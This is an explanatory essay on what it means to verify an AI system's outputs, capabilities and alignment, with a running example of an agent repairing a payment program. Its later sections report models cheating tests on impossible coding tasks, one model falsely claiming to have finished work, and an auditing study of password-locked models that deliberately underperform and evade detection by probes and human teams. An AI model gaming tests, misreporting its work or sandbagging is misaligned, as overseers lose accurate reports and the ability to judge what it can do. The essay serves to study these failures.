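# Verifying an AI system's outputs, its capabilities and its alignment: three different claims

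## The three claims and how they differ

Verifying an AI system means establishing that a claim about it is true, and there are three kinds of claim. An *output claim* is that a particular output, such as a program or a translation, meets a stated requirement. A *capability claim* is that the system would reliably succeed at a certain kind of task, under stated conditions, if someone directed it to. A *disposition claim* is that the system tends to act or not act in a certain way across a stated range of circumstances. A *propensity* is a disposition measured as the rate at which a system does something when it has the opportunity. *Alignment* means that a system's dispositions are safe and as intended, including in circumstances nobody tested, so calling a system aligned is a very broad disposition claim.

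People use the same everyday words for all three claims. A manager who says that an AI system "works", or that the company has "verified" it, may mean any of them, and evidence that settles one claim can have almost no bearing on the others.

### A repair to a payment program

Suppose a company's payment program sometimes charges a customer twice. This happens when the network drops after the bank has taken the money but before its confirmation arrives, so the program sends the request again. The company asks an AI agent to fix the fault. An agent is a language model inside software that lets it read files, change code and run commands. The agent proposes giving each payment a unique number that stays the same when the program repeats a request, so that the bank can recognise the repeat and ignore it.

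An engineer reads the agent's change and says this repair is correct. Her manager, planning next month's work, says the agent can repair faults like this one. The head of security wants to know that the agent would not misuse its access to the program, for example by copying card numbers or switching off a safety check that slows its work.

### Specification, and the two senses of "verification"

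Calling a program "correct" has no definite meaning until someone states what the program should do, and that statement is its *specification*. The philosopher of computer science Raymond Turner writes that "something is a specification when it is given correctness jurisdiction over an artefact" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Computer Science*). This means that if the program and its specification disagree, the program is at fault.

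A specification can still miss what people wanted. The encyclopedia's example is a telephone app intended to filter out calls from call centres. Its specification lists requirements, such as keeping a blacklist of numbers, updating it at set intervals and checking each incoming call against it. An app could meet all of these and still let through a call centre that changed its number yesterday. In the payment case, a repair that blocked every payment would satisfy the specification "no customer pays twice for one order". Engineers therefore separate verification from validation. According to SEBoK's *Verification (glossary)*, part of a reference guide to systems engineering, verification means comparing a system with its stated requirements, while validation means checking whether it is the right system for its intended use.

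"Verification" has a strict sense, proof, and a loose sense, evidence, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has a glossary entry for each. NIST defines *formal verification* as a systematic process that uses mathematical reasoning to establish that a system satisfies its specification. Its entry for *verification* collects looser definitions, and most of those that concern systems require only "objective evidence" that the system fulfils its requirements, which a good set of tests can provide.

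The gap between evidence and proof is large even for small programs. Course material from Harvey Mudd College uses the example of a routine that multiplies two 32-bit numbers. There are 2⁶⁴ possible pairs of inputs, and testing them all at one pair per nanosecond would take about 585 years. Any practical test covers a tiny sample, and whether the routine works on the remaining pairs has to be inferred. A proof can cover every pair, but it needs a formal specification. According to the same material, writing one is sometimes harder than writing the software, and it seldom captures everything people intend. A proof about the payment program would therefore not show whether the company had specified the right thing.

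Researchers can sometimes prove an output claim. For claims about the dispositions of present language models, they have only evidence, most of it from observing the models' behaviour. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, judge that practically all useful assessments are behavioural at present, because researchers do not yet understand models' internal workings well enough to use them for rigorous safety evaluations.

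### The logical form of each claim

The output claim concerns one item. If *r* is the repair and *S* is the specification, the claim is *S(r)*, meaning that the repair satisfies the specification. The agent is not a term in the claim, so the claim would be equally true or false if a person had written the same lines. It can still be hard to establish, since *S* may cover a great many cases, such as every order and every way the network can fail.

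A capability claim has an existential form, in other words it begins with "there is". Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, work out a definition on which a model has a capability when it would reliably succeed if it "tried". In simplified form:

*There is some set of conditions B such that, across tasks of kind Q, the system reliably succeeds under B when its output is directed at the task.*

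The conditions include the wording of the request, the tools and the procedure that picks the model's words. One suitable set of conditions is enough, and the choice can greatly change the result. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, describe a test in which GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of a set of buffer overflows, a type of software vulnerability. When a project called Naptime put different software around the same model, it exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% with several attempts. The 5% figure was accurate for one *B* but greatly understated what the model could do.

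The disposition claim is universal:

*In every circumstance c in the range C, the system does not misuse its access.*

If "never" is too strict, the claim can be that the rate of misuse stays below a stated level throughout *C*. Either way, *C* must include every circumstance the system will meet. For the payment agent, that includes routine cases where it has a fault to repair and nothing to gain by misconduct. It also includes cases where misconduct would help it, such as when a check prevents it from finishing a task and nobody is reading the logs.

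This difference in form changes who picks the cases. Someone who wants to establish a capability may choose the conditions and keep adjusting them until something works. For a disposition, users, attackers and accident determine the circumstances, and the tester has to guess them beforehand. Harding and Sharadin add that how reliably a model must succeed to count as having a capability depends on what is at stake. With a harmful capability, people may care whether there is any situation in which the model does the harmful thing. For example, a company would worry about an agent that could break into its payment records even one time in fifty.

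| Claim | Logical form | Typical evidence | What a single counterexample shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output: this repair is correct | One item satisfies the specification | Tests, review by an engineer, sometimes a proof | One order that the repaired program charges twice refutes the claim |
| Capability: the agent can repair such faults | Under some suitable conditions, success is reliable | Success rates over many tasks, with serious effort to find good conditions | One failed repair refutes very little; another attempt or a better request may succeed |
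| Disposition: the agent would not misuse its access | In every circumstance in the range, no misuse (or a rate below a stated level) | Observed conduct across varied situations, including tempting ones | One act of misuse refutes "never"; where the claim is a rate, it shows that the rate is above zero |

How much a single favourable case proves also depends on the claim. Barnett and Thiergart hold that completing a task "conclusively establishes" that a system has the capability and sets a lower bound on what it can do. That seems too strong for one success, which may be luck, but reasonable for a repeatable success. They acknowledge that it is unclear how far a capability shown in one setting carries over to another. The head of security can learn very little from a single occasion of good conduct, because nearly any agent, including a dangerous one, behaves well on most occasions.

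### How the claims come apart

A system that usually fails can still produce a correct repair. Harding and Sharadin imagine a model called UNIFORM that ignores its input and picks each fragment of text at random. There is a tiny chance that it would print exactly the repair the company needs. The repair would be correct, but UNIFORM would still have no ability to repair payment programs. In another of their examples, a user tells a language model to answer 57 to whatever comes next, then asks for the sum of 23 and 34. The answer, 57, is correct, but it is no evidence that the model can add.

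Less contrived systems fall in between. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of an invented model that makes four attempts at each of ten tasks. It solves nine tasks at least once, but none on all four attempts. Whether the model "can do" nine tasks or none depends on how much reliability "can do" requires, but each of its successful outputs is correct either way.

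A capable system can also get something wrong. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) lists some ordinary reasons: an unlucky run, an ambiguous question, or a fault in the software that reads the answer. Philosophers and cognitive scientists distinguish *competence*, which is having an ability, from *performance*, which is showing it, and *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) applies the distinction to AI systems. If the payment agent fails because the company forgot to give it the file that contains the fault, it has performed poorly, but its competence is unchanged.

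A capable system can still be unsafe. An agent might repair every fault the company gives it and, on rare occasions, also copy card numbers to an outside address. Its skill may even increase the danger, since an agent that understands where the program charges customers twice also understands how to make it do so. But capability does not imply bad conduct. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young give the example of a model that may know how to instruct somebody to develop a bioweapon but refrains from doing so.

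A disposition can also spoil a task that the system has the skill to do. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a system that is good at assigning staff to jobs but is biased about gender or age, and so makes poor assignments wherever those factors are present. An observer who looked only at the results might conclude that it lacked the skill. In the paper's experiments on six families of language models, capabilities and propensities together predicted the models' behaviour better than either alone. This is some evidence that the two carry separate information in practice as well as in logic, although the tests used multiple-choice questions, which are very different from the work an agent would do on a company's accounts.

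A system can be safe but incompetent. Suppose another agent searches for the fault, fails to find it, says so and changes nothing. The company has no use for this agent, but so far has no reason to fear it.

An AI agent's harmless record has two possible explanations. The agent may be disposed not to misuse its access, or it may be unable to. *A Logic of Inability* (Wang, 2026) illustrates the difference with a locked door, which makes a person unable to enter, not merely unwilling. The paper uses coalition logic, a formal theory of what groups of agents can bring about. An agent *can ensure* a result if it has some action that produces the result whatever everyone else does. It is *unable to ensure* the result if, for each of its actions, the others can act in a way that prevents the result.

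An agent that cannot ensure a result may still bring it about. For example, an agent may be unable to ensure that money leaves a company's account, because an alert employee could always block the transfer, but the money may still leave on a day when no employee is alert. Wang stresses that even when an agent cannot ensure a result, its opponents may have no single action that rules the result out. A company that wants protection should look for this stronger condition, a single measure of its own that prevents the loss whatever the agent does, such as giving the agent an account without the right to make transfers. The company's safety from unwanted transfers then no longer depends on the agent's disposition.

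### Giving a system more freedom

Confusing the three claims does the most damage when someone has to decide what an AI system may do on its own. Suppose the payment agent has made two hundred repairs in three months. Engineers checked every one before it took effect, and all were correct. The company is now considering letting the agent change the live program without review.

The record establishes two hundred output claims. It is also good evidence of a capability, at least for faults like those two hundred and with the tools the agent had. It is much weaker evidence about misuse than it looks, because engineers read every change first, so the agent had few occasions, perhaps none, on which a harmful change would have got through. The new arrangement creates those occasions. The company has evidence about one range of circumstances *C*, and its decision would replace that range with a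 larger one. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the same point about deployment in general, that a system assessed under restricted access may present different risks when it has more powerful tools, different users or a different institution around it.

The opposite mistake is to read a poor test result as a sign of safety. Developers sometimes defend a system with a *safety case*, a structured argument that it is safe. Barnett and Thiergart observe that these arguments often assume that a model which does not show a dangerous capability in tests probably cannot cause harm with it. But a model has a capability if it can perform the task under some conditions, so failure under the conditions testers tried does not rule the capability out. The GPT-4 Turbo figures show how much such tests can miss. Barnett and Thiergart also argue that good conduct in tests would not establish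 safety, since a system that behaves safely there may have propensities that lead to harm in new situations.

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) treats both kinds of claim as necessary, because assessing certain hazards requires knowing a system's dangerous capabilities, and judging how likely those capabilities are to cause harm requires knowing the system's propensity to use them. It also states that current tests are generally not sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability or behaviour. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young expect propensities to matter more relative to capabilities as systems improve, because a lack of skill will less often prevent dangerous conduct. An agent too clumsy to alter the payment program unnoticed is safe in that respect whatever its dispositions, but it loses some of that protection as it gets better at repairs.

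The company could avoid part of the problem by keeping the agent away from live payments. It would then need to verify its own access controls, which is a more familiar job. But this doesn't help once the company wants the agent to handle live payments.

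## What it means for an output to be correct, and how that is checked

An output can be correct by one specification and wrong by another. In the payment example, suppose the bank stores each payment's unique number for only 24 hours. The repair is correct if the specification forbids a second charge only when the program repeats a request within that time. But if the specification forbids a second charge however late the repeat comes, the repair is wrong, because after a two-day outage the bank will have deleted the number.

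The engineer can check the repair with a machine-checked proof, tests, or human code review. Any of these checks could miss the two-day outage.

### Machine-checked proof

Lean is a proof assistant, a program in which people write mathematical statements and proofs in a formal language. A small component called the kernel checks each finished proof and accepts it only if every step follows by fixed rules from the axioms, definitions and earlier results. It applies the same rules whether a mathematician or an AI system wrote the proof, so nobody has to trust the author. Unless the kernel has a fault, any formal statement whose proof it accepts follows from the axioms.

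Checking a proof in Lean doesn't establish that the formal statement expresses what people meant. Suppose a company wants a proof that its program never takes a customer's balance below zero, and somebody writes balances as natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on). Natural numbers include no negatives, and in Lean's natural-number subtraction, 2 − 5 is 0 by convention. Lean will therefore accept a one-line proof that the balance minus the charge is at least zero, since every natural number is. The proof is valid, but the program could still charge £5 to a customer who has £2.

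A theorem can also rest on a false assumption about the world. To prove the payment repair correct, someone has to describe the bank in Lean. The obvious description is that the bank ignores any payment number it has already received, which implies that no customer pays twice. But the real bank keeps a record of payment numbers for only 24 hours, so the theorem doesn't guarantee this for the real bank. Lean cannot detect the mismatch, so somebody has to compare the assumption with the bank's documentation.

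Proofs of this kind take a lot of work. In *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation*, Ma (2026) describes how mathematicians use a tool called leanblueprint to divide a long theorem into a graph of shorter claims that many people can work on separately. Ma wants scientists to lay out their arguments in a similar way, but accepts that outside mathematics this would make arguments easier to inspect without making them certain.

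### Test suites

A test runs a program on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. SWE-bench is a benchmark (a standard set of tasks) built from real faults in open-source Python projects. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), by the AI developer OpenAI, describes its testing arrangement, which is typical. Each task has two groups of tests. The first group fails on the original code and should pass once the fault is fixed. The second passes both before and after a good repair, so it detects damage to features that already worked. The model has no access to the tests, and its repair counts as correct only if it passes all of them.

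The engineer could do the same for the payment program. One test would cut the network after the bank has taken the money, let the program repeat its request a few seconds later, and count the charges. Others would check that ordinary payments and refunds still work.

If the repair passes, the engineer knows that the program behaved as expected on those inputs and on that machine. She doesn't know how it behaves on inputs the tests leave out, which might include a repeat after two days, or whether it has effects that no test checks for. If the repair also wrote every card number into an unprotected file, a test that only counts charges would still pass. A failure can also be misleading, since some tests in the original SWE-bench could fail just because of the operating system or Python version.

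### Human judgement

Many outputs have no formal statement to prove and no expected result to compare with, so someone has to read them and judge whether they are correct. Ma describes what this involves for a scientific paper. The reader has to find the main claims and the evidence for each, recover unstated assumptions, check that the evidence supports the claims, judge whether the methods suit the question, and keep track of the limitations. A reviewer can often get a first idea of whether a result is new or important from the abstract. Checking whether it is valid takes longer, because each new reader has to reconstruct the whole argument.

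A favourable review shows that someone with certain knowledge looked for a certain time and found nothing serious enough to object to. Its value as evidence depends on what the reviewer knows and how long they look. An engineer who once worked at a bank might ask how long the bank keeps payment numbers, while another might approve the repair in five minutes. Jan Leike, an alignment researcher, says in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* that people are not very good at finding all the bugs in code, which is why so much code has bugs. On the benchmarks that Ma cites, automated reviewers also miss too many of the significant errors in scientific manuscripts to be a useful filter.

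### Is checking easier than producing?

One argument for delegating work to AI systems is that judging work usually takes less effort than doing it. For example, the task might be to find the two prime numbers whose product is 8,051. Someone working by hand could try dividing by each prime in turn (2, 3, 5, 7 and so on) and would reach the first factor, 83, on the 23rd attempt. Someone given the answer "83 × 97" needs only one multiplication and a quick check that both numbers are prime.

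As a number grows, finding its prime factors becomes far harder relative to checking them. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (2024) considers the product of two 1,000-digit primes, whose factors are practically impossible to find but take a split second to check. An unreliable AI system could be very useful for problems like this, since rejecting its wrong answers would take almost no effort.

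*Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives Sudoku and crosswords as further examples, along with a website like Instagram, which a team of engineers takes years to write but people can quickly check is working. The website is a weaker example than the puzzles, because someone who loads the page and sees that it displays photographs has learned very little about whether it stores passwords safely.

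John Wentworth's *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* objects that the usual examples of checking being easier than producing, such as factoring and Sudoku, come from a biased sample. They belong to NP, roughly the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. Computer scientists widely believe that some problems in this class are hard to solve. So the examples support only the claim that checking is easier than producing among problems where checking is easy, which Wentworth calls "rather a less impressive claim".

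His counterexample concerns programs that halt, meaning that they eventually stop. Producing one is trivial, since a single line that prints "1" will do. Checking means taking a program and determining whether it halts, and no procedure can do this for every program. (Rice's theorem extends the result to nearly every question about what programs do.)

Several people replied under the post that this compares two different jobs. The producer writes one program he chooses, but the checker has to handle every possible program. The difficulty disappears if the checker also has only that one program to deal with, because anyone can see that the one-line program halts. The producer's job becomes impossible too if he has to list exactly which programs up to some size limit halt. A customer who wants a program that halts can also reject any that doesn't obviously halt, or ask for a proof along with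 the program. No procedure can decide in general whether a program computes a given function, but checking a proof that it does is easy, and Lean's kernel performs this kind of check.

I think that answers the halting example, but not another one in the discussion, which involves semiprimes, numbers that are the product of two primes. The producer multiplies two enormous primes and hands over only the result. This single item is easy to make, but the checker apparently has to factor it to confirm that it is a semiprime. The problem goes away if the producer also hands over the two primes. How hard an output is to check therefore depends partly on the evidence that comes with it.

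No short piece of evidence can settle some claims. One commenter's example is the claim that a plan contains no hidden message. Someone could read the entire plan and still not be sure, even if there is no message. Software security has the same difficulty. A claim that a program has a particular hole is often easy to check, because the person making it can demonstrate the attack, but checking a claim that the program has no holes means ruling out every possible attack.

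In Leike's proposal, a second language model points out possible bugs and a person judges whether each one is real, which is much easier than finding bugs. But another commenter on Wentworth's post observes that fixing the reported bugs one by one does not by itself give anyone a reason to believe that none remain.

The disagreement is partly about how much assurance people need. Reviewing a paper is easier than writing one, but a critic in the discussion argues that this is only because reviewers are allowed to miss errors. If missing one carried a death sentence, hardly anyone would feel competent to review. His opponent replies that nobody would be competent to write a paper under that threat either, and that people can delegate work if they have a fair chance of catching fraud. That seems right for ordinary work, where a company can correct a mistake later, but it is much less reassuring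 where one missed fault would be disastrous.

They also disagree about what would count as evidence. The optimist wants to see software with a flaw that remains hard to recognise after someone points it out. He looked at results from the Underhanded C contest, in which programmers hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking code, and thought lay readers could recognise the tricks fairly quickly once someone explained them. The critic says people would mostly fail to notice harder cases, so the lack of known examples proves little. In software, at least, a person who claims to have found a hole can prove it by breaking in.

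Checking is reliably easier than producing when the claim is that something specific is wrong, such as that the repaired program charged a particular order twice, or when a correctness claim comes with a proof that a machine can check. For other correctness claims, whether checking is easier depends on the case.

### Crisp and fuzzy tasks

Everything so far assumes that people would recognise a correct output if they had enough time. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) questions this for much of AI safety research. The paper places tasks on a spectrum from *crisp* to *fuzzy*. Crisp tasks, such as proving a mathematical result, have clear criteria, and experts reliably agree about success. Fuzzy tasks, such as working out what a research paper implies, have criteria that are harder to state, and reasonable experts may disagree about success.

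A fuzzy task can still be easy to judge. Almost nobody can define exactly which arrangements of pixels show a bus, but people readily agree on whether a picture contains one. Bowkis and colleagues worry about fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Their historical example is the luminiferous aether, a medium that most nineteenth-century physicists believed carried light. A panel of leading physicists in 1870 would probably have approved a paper that assumed it, and adding more physicists would not have helped. Experiment and a better theory eventually corrected the mistake, but a field can rely on such correction only where researchers can test their ideas and being wrong for a while is acceptable.

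This limits what human approval can establish. Agreement among experts is good evidence that an output is correct when the task is crisp, but on a fuzzy task it may mainly reflect a blind spot they share. The payment repair is fairly crisp if the only question is whether anyone pays twice. If the company also asks for code that is "easy to maintain", two good engineers may disagree about the same lines.

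### Audits of two coding benchmarks

Writing code is usually a crisp task, and Bowkis and colleagues give code for an experiment as one example. Even so, it has proved difficult to write tests that separate correct from incorrect code.

In 2024 OpenAI tried to remove faulty problems from SWE-bench. Three experts independently reviewed each of 1,699 problems, and OpenAI kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. By early 2026 the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI asked whether the remaining failures were the fault of the models or of the benchmark. It chose 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs, and had at least six engineers examine each one. They found serious faults in the tests or the description of 59.4% of these problems.

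In 35.5% of the 138 problems, the tests were too narrow: they required a detail the description did not specify. The tests for one problem, from the Python tool Pylint, import a function named `get_annotation`. The description never mentions this name, so a correct repair that names its function differently fails immediately. In another 18.8%, the tests were too wide and checked for things nobody had asked for. One problem from the mathematics library SymPy describes a single fault, but its tests come from a change that fixed three, and models often repaired the described fault and failed the tests for the other two. Another 5.1% had various other flaws.

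The 59.4% applies only to the 138 problems OpenAI audited, which it picked from those a model had struggled with. It amounts to about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark's 500. Tests that are too narrow or too wide reject good repairs, so an output can fail them and still be correct.

The audit also found suspicious passes. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only` that the description does not explicitly mention. The model's written reasoning linked the parameter to a particular version of the software, so the answer was apparently in its training data. A memorized fix may still be correct, so this does little to weaken the claim that the output is correct, but it does undermine the inference that the model could fix a fault that was not in its training data.

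OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026 after a second audit. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter first marked 286 of the 731 public tasks as possibly broken. AI agents then investigated these tasks and a researcher made the final decision, which gave a count of 200 broken tasks (27.4%). Five engineers separately reviewed each task and counted 249 (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

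Many of these tasks also had overly strict tests or vague descriptions, but some had tests that checked so little of the requested feature that an incomplete repair could pass. The engineers chose this as the most common problem for 9.4% of the benchmark, or about 69 tasks, and the agents for 4.1%, or about 30. This is direct evidence that an output can pass its tests without being correct. The two counts differ enough that the true number is uncertain, and judging whether a test is fair seems rather imprecise itself.

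Judging by the scores, models passed many of the broken tasks. The best pass rate on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, so the best model failed fewer than 20% of the tasks. If 30% of the tasks were broken, it passed at least a third of those, even if all its failures were on broken tasks. Some of those passes may be complete repairs in which the model guessed a hidden requirement, and others may be incomplete repairs that the tests let through. Models may also have copied solutions. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, Artificial Analysis, which publishes rankings of models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

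### When the model tries to pass the test

A weak test is a bigger problem when someone writes the code to pass the test. The payment agent could write a fix that recognises the order number used in the test and prevents the second charge for that order only. The test would pass, but customers would still pay twice.

Developers look for this behaviour by giving models coding tasks that nobody can complete honestly, so any apparent success must come from a trick. Bowkis and colleagues cite a finding by the AI developer Anthropic that its model Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests on such tasks 45% of the time by default. The rate fell to 12.5% when Anthropic added an instruction against cheating.

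OpenAI reports a related test in its system card for GPT-5.5, the document that describes the model and its safety tests. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found that the model lied about having completed an impossible programming task in 29% of samples, compared with 7% for GPT-5.4 and 10% for GPT-5.3 Codex. Apollo found no deceptive actions on its other tests of this kind.

Anthropic counted attempts to cheat and Apollo counted false reports, so these figures do not show which company's model is more honest. The tasks were also designed to be impossible, and the rates on ordinary work could be much lower. But a company does not always know in advance which of its tasks are impossible, so if the agent reports that it has fixed the payment fault, the engineer should check that it has.

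Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, the successor to Opus 4.7, has since reported that the model is much less likely than any earlier model to leave flawed code unreported. It also reports that the model tends to reason about how graders will score its work, with only modest effects on its behaviour so far. This focus on graders would matter because, as Bowkis and colleagues explain, training a model on human approval removes the mistakes that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss. The remaining errors are then harder to find than those of a person who makes the same number of mistakes.

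### Mathematics with and without formal proofs

Suppose an AI system writes a manuscript with a proof of a new theorem. It may give the proof only in ordinary prose, or also in Lean.

When a proof is written in Lean, the model's persuasiveness doesn't matter, because the kernel checks every step. A mathematician still has to read the formal statement and the definitions it relies on to make sure they express the theorem in the manuscript and not something easier. This is often much less work than checking the proof.

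Without a Lean proof, a specialist has to follow the whole argument and may accept a proof that reads well but is wrong. Bowkis and colleagues list compelling but false proofs among the errors that current models make. Proving a theorem is a standard example of a crisp task, but a reader may need weeks to check whether a particular proof is correct.

Even a perfect formal proof doesn't show whether the theorem is new or worth knowing. Mathematicians still have to judge that from their knowledge of the field.

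## What it means for a system to have a capability, and how that is tested

A single correct repair may be luck or a memorised answer. To learn what the payment agent can do, the company has to give it many tasks and then interpret its successes and failures.

Harding and Sharadin define a capability in terms of what a model would do if it "tried". Philosophers have analysed human abilities this way since the early twentieth century. On this analysis, saying that someone can swim means that she would swim if she tried. It is less obvious what trying means for a language model.

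### What "trying" means for a language model

Reliable success is not enough for a capability, because it can be a coincidence. Harding and Sharadin imagine a man called Kevin who separates the genuine Ming dynasty vases in a collection from the forgeries without a mistake. He sorts them by condition, and the forgeries happen to be the vases in the worst condition. He would fail on a well-preserved forgery.

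Their definition excludes such cases. A model can do X only if, under some set of background conditions, it reliably succeeds at X whenever its output is best explained by its being directed at X.

"Directed at X" replaces "tried" and doesn't require the model to have intentions. Harding and Sharadin suggest a behavioural test. An output is directed at X if it changes when someone alters the input in a way that is relevant to X, and stays the same when the alteration is irrelevant.

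Suppose a model answers "What is 23 + 34?" with 57. If it is adding, its answer should change when 23 becomes 24, and should stay at 57 when the question becomes "What is the sum of 23 and 34?" A model instructed to answer 57 to everything fails the first part of this test. A model instructed to give a random number between 50 and 60 fails the second part, because its answer varies when only the wording changes. A model can also pass both parts but add badly, for example by answering 58 to the original question and 59 when 23 becomes 24, regardless of wording.

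To test for a capability, testers can run the model on many queries under several sets of conditions, discard the outputs that were not directed at the task, and measure the success rate among the rest. If the rate is high enough under any one set of conditions, the model has the capability. Harding and Sharadin warn that the result becomes less trustworthy as testers discard more outputs.

The behavioural test doesn't work for every task. In translation, for example, almost any change to the input matters, so there may be no irrelevant change to try. Two explanations can also predict the same behaviour, and Harding and Sharadin think researchers will sometimes have to look at a model's internal workings to choose between them.

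### Tasks that stand for the ability

To test whether a system can repair payment programs, testers have to choose particular faults and decide what counts as repairing each one. Harding and Sharadin call this choice an *operationalisation construct*. It consists of queries, which give the model a chance to show the ability, and a success condition for each query. A benchmark turns one such construct into a fixed set of tasks with a score.

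A test has *construct validity* if success on it is good evidence of the ability. Kevin's results on Yuan vases are evidence that he can judge Ming vases only if the two kinds are similar enough. One sign of validity is that different tests of the same ability give similar results. Another is *ecological validity*, the test's resemblance to the situations in which people will use the system. If the company tests its agent on faults that are each confined to one file, but its real faults spread across several programs, a high score supports a narrower claim than the company needs.

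The success condition can also be flawed. The coding tests that required a function name missing from the task description partly measured whether a model could guess the name.

Ecological validity is a concern for one of the best-known measures of AI progress. METR, a research organisation, compares models by the length of the software tasks they can complete. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, objects that these tasks are well-defined, self-contained and easy to check, whereas in a workplace it may be unclear what needs doing, and people may disagree about whether it was done well.

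METR added longer and more open-ended tasks in November 2026. According to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), one task was to design new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's staff judged none of the models' designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A high score on the coding tasks is therefore weak evidence that a model can do research requiring judgement.

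### Why prompts, sampling and tools are background conditions

A language model is a function that takes a list of *tokens* (words or pieces of words) and returns a score for every token that could come next. To test the model, somebody has to word the question, choose a rule for picking tokens from their scores (the *sampling* method), and decide whether the model may run code or look things up.

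Harding and Sharadin count all of these as background conditions, because researchers vary them between tests and still consider it the same model. They accept that this is largely a convention. If a piece of software accompanied the model in every test, it would make sense to treat it as part of the model.

Changing the conditions can improve results in two ways. If testers put a few solved examples before the question, the model is more likely to attempt the right task. If they ask it to write out its reasoning first, it is more likely to succeed once it attempts the task. Neither change alters the function, so on this account the better result reveals a capability the model already had.

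### An objection from perfect training

Developers train models to refuse harmful requests. Harding and Sharadin think this training mostly leaves the capability intact and makes the model less likely to "try", since clever prompts can get around the refusals and a little more training can undo them.

But if the training worked so well that no prompt could get the model to attempt hate speech, most people would say the training had removed the ability. It might still be true that the model would succeed if it tried, and the definition would then count it as able to write hate speech.

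Harding and Sharadin reply with an amendment from the literature on human abilities. The model must have some action practically available to it such that, if it tried that action, it would typically do X. For a model that only writes text, an action is available to the extent that the model is likely to write text that amounts to doing it. If training has made all such text extremely unlikely, the action is not available and the model no longer has the ability.

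This deals with the imaginary case but is hard to apply to a real one. A developer who claims to have removed an ability would have to show that the text is extremely unlikely under every prompt, and nobody can try every prompt.

### Why failure shows less than success

Reliable success on fresh tasks under one set of conditions is enough to show a capability, but failure never strictly rules one out, because conditions that nobody has tried might still work. Failure is still evidence, and its strength depends on *elicitation*, the effort testers spend on getting a system to do its best. Suppose the engineer thinks it equally likely that the agent can or can't repair a certain kind of fault. Let *e* be the probability that her test would bring out the capability if the agent has it, and assume that an agent without the capability always fails. If the agent fails, the probability that it has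 the capability anyway is

(1 − *e*) / (2 − *e*).

This probability falls from 50% to about 9% after a thorough test (*e* = 0.9), but only to 44% after a hasty one (*e* = 0.2).

Refusals are even weaker evidence. A model that declines to write a computer virus has not attempted the task, so under Harding and Sharadin's procedure the tester should discard the refusal rather than count it as a failure.

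### Sandbagging

A system may also fail a test because it is *sandbagging*, or deliberately underperforming. A developer might train a model to do badly on tests of dangerous skills, or a model might underperform as part of its own strategy. Ordinary elicitation may then do little to reveal the skill, and a low score is weak evidence that the model lacks it.

On a multiple-choice test, a low enough score can be evidence that the test-taker knows the answers. With four options per question, someone who guesses gets about 25 out of 100 right. The chance of getting 10 or fewer right by guessing is below one in a thousand, so a score that low suggests the test-taker recognised the right answers and avoided them. Clinical neuropsychologists have long used tests based on this principle.

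*Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) tested the idea on small language models instructed to underperform, but their scores did not fall below chance in this way. A follow-up, *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026), found that one of these models, Llama-3-8B, had mostly favoured a particular answer position. A score near chance therefore does not prove that a model lacks the knowledge.

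In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tested how well people can detect sandbagging with a fuller set of methods. The researchers, from the UK AI Security Institute, FAR.AI and Anthropic, split into two teams. The red team prepared five models and trained two of them to underperform on some tests unless the input contained a password, which let the researchers confirm that the models still had the ability. The other three models did not sandbag, but the red team gave two of them odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to attract suspicion. The blue team had to identify the sandbagging models.

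In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours. It could read the models' answers, try different prompts and use *probes*, which are simple classifiers that look for signs of deception in a model's internal activity. It classified only one of the five models correctly. It suspected all three models that weren't sandbagging, and it was confident that one of the two sandbagging models was the only model fit for release. One of the models it wrongly suspected was a copy of a small model with extra layers that did nothing. The team had expected this model to perform better, so it found the poor results suspicious.

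The probes did better than the team realised and gave a correct signal on one sandbagger, but the double negatives also triggered them. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) also cites earlier work showing that probes vary between models and struggle to generalise across types of deception.

In the second phase, the blue team had 80 more person-hours and could train the models. Training one sandbagger on a single correct answer to a test question raised its scores so much that the team identified it. The team finished with two of the five models right. The other sandbagger underperformed on the hacking exercises, and the team ran out of time to try the same training on those. The researchers later found that training on one example would have raised that model's score by about 35 percentage points.

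Training on a single example restored the full performance of both sandbaggers. It also raised some of the other models' scores, including a gain of 10 percentage points for one model on difficult science questions. An improvement therefore did not prove that a model had been sandbagging.

A tester who only wants to know what a model can do can train it on an example and measure it again, without having to prove that it was sandbagging. According to Harding and Sharadin, training strictly speaking produces a new model, but if very little training is enough to bring out a skill, that is indirect evidence that the original model had it.

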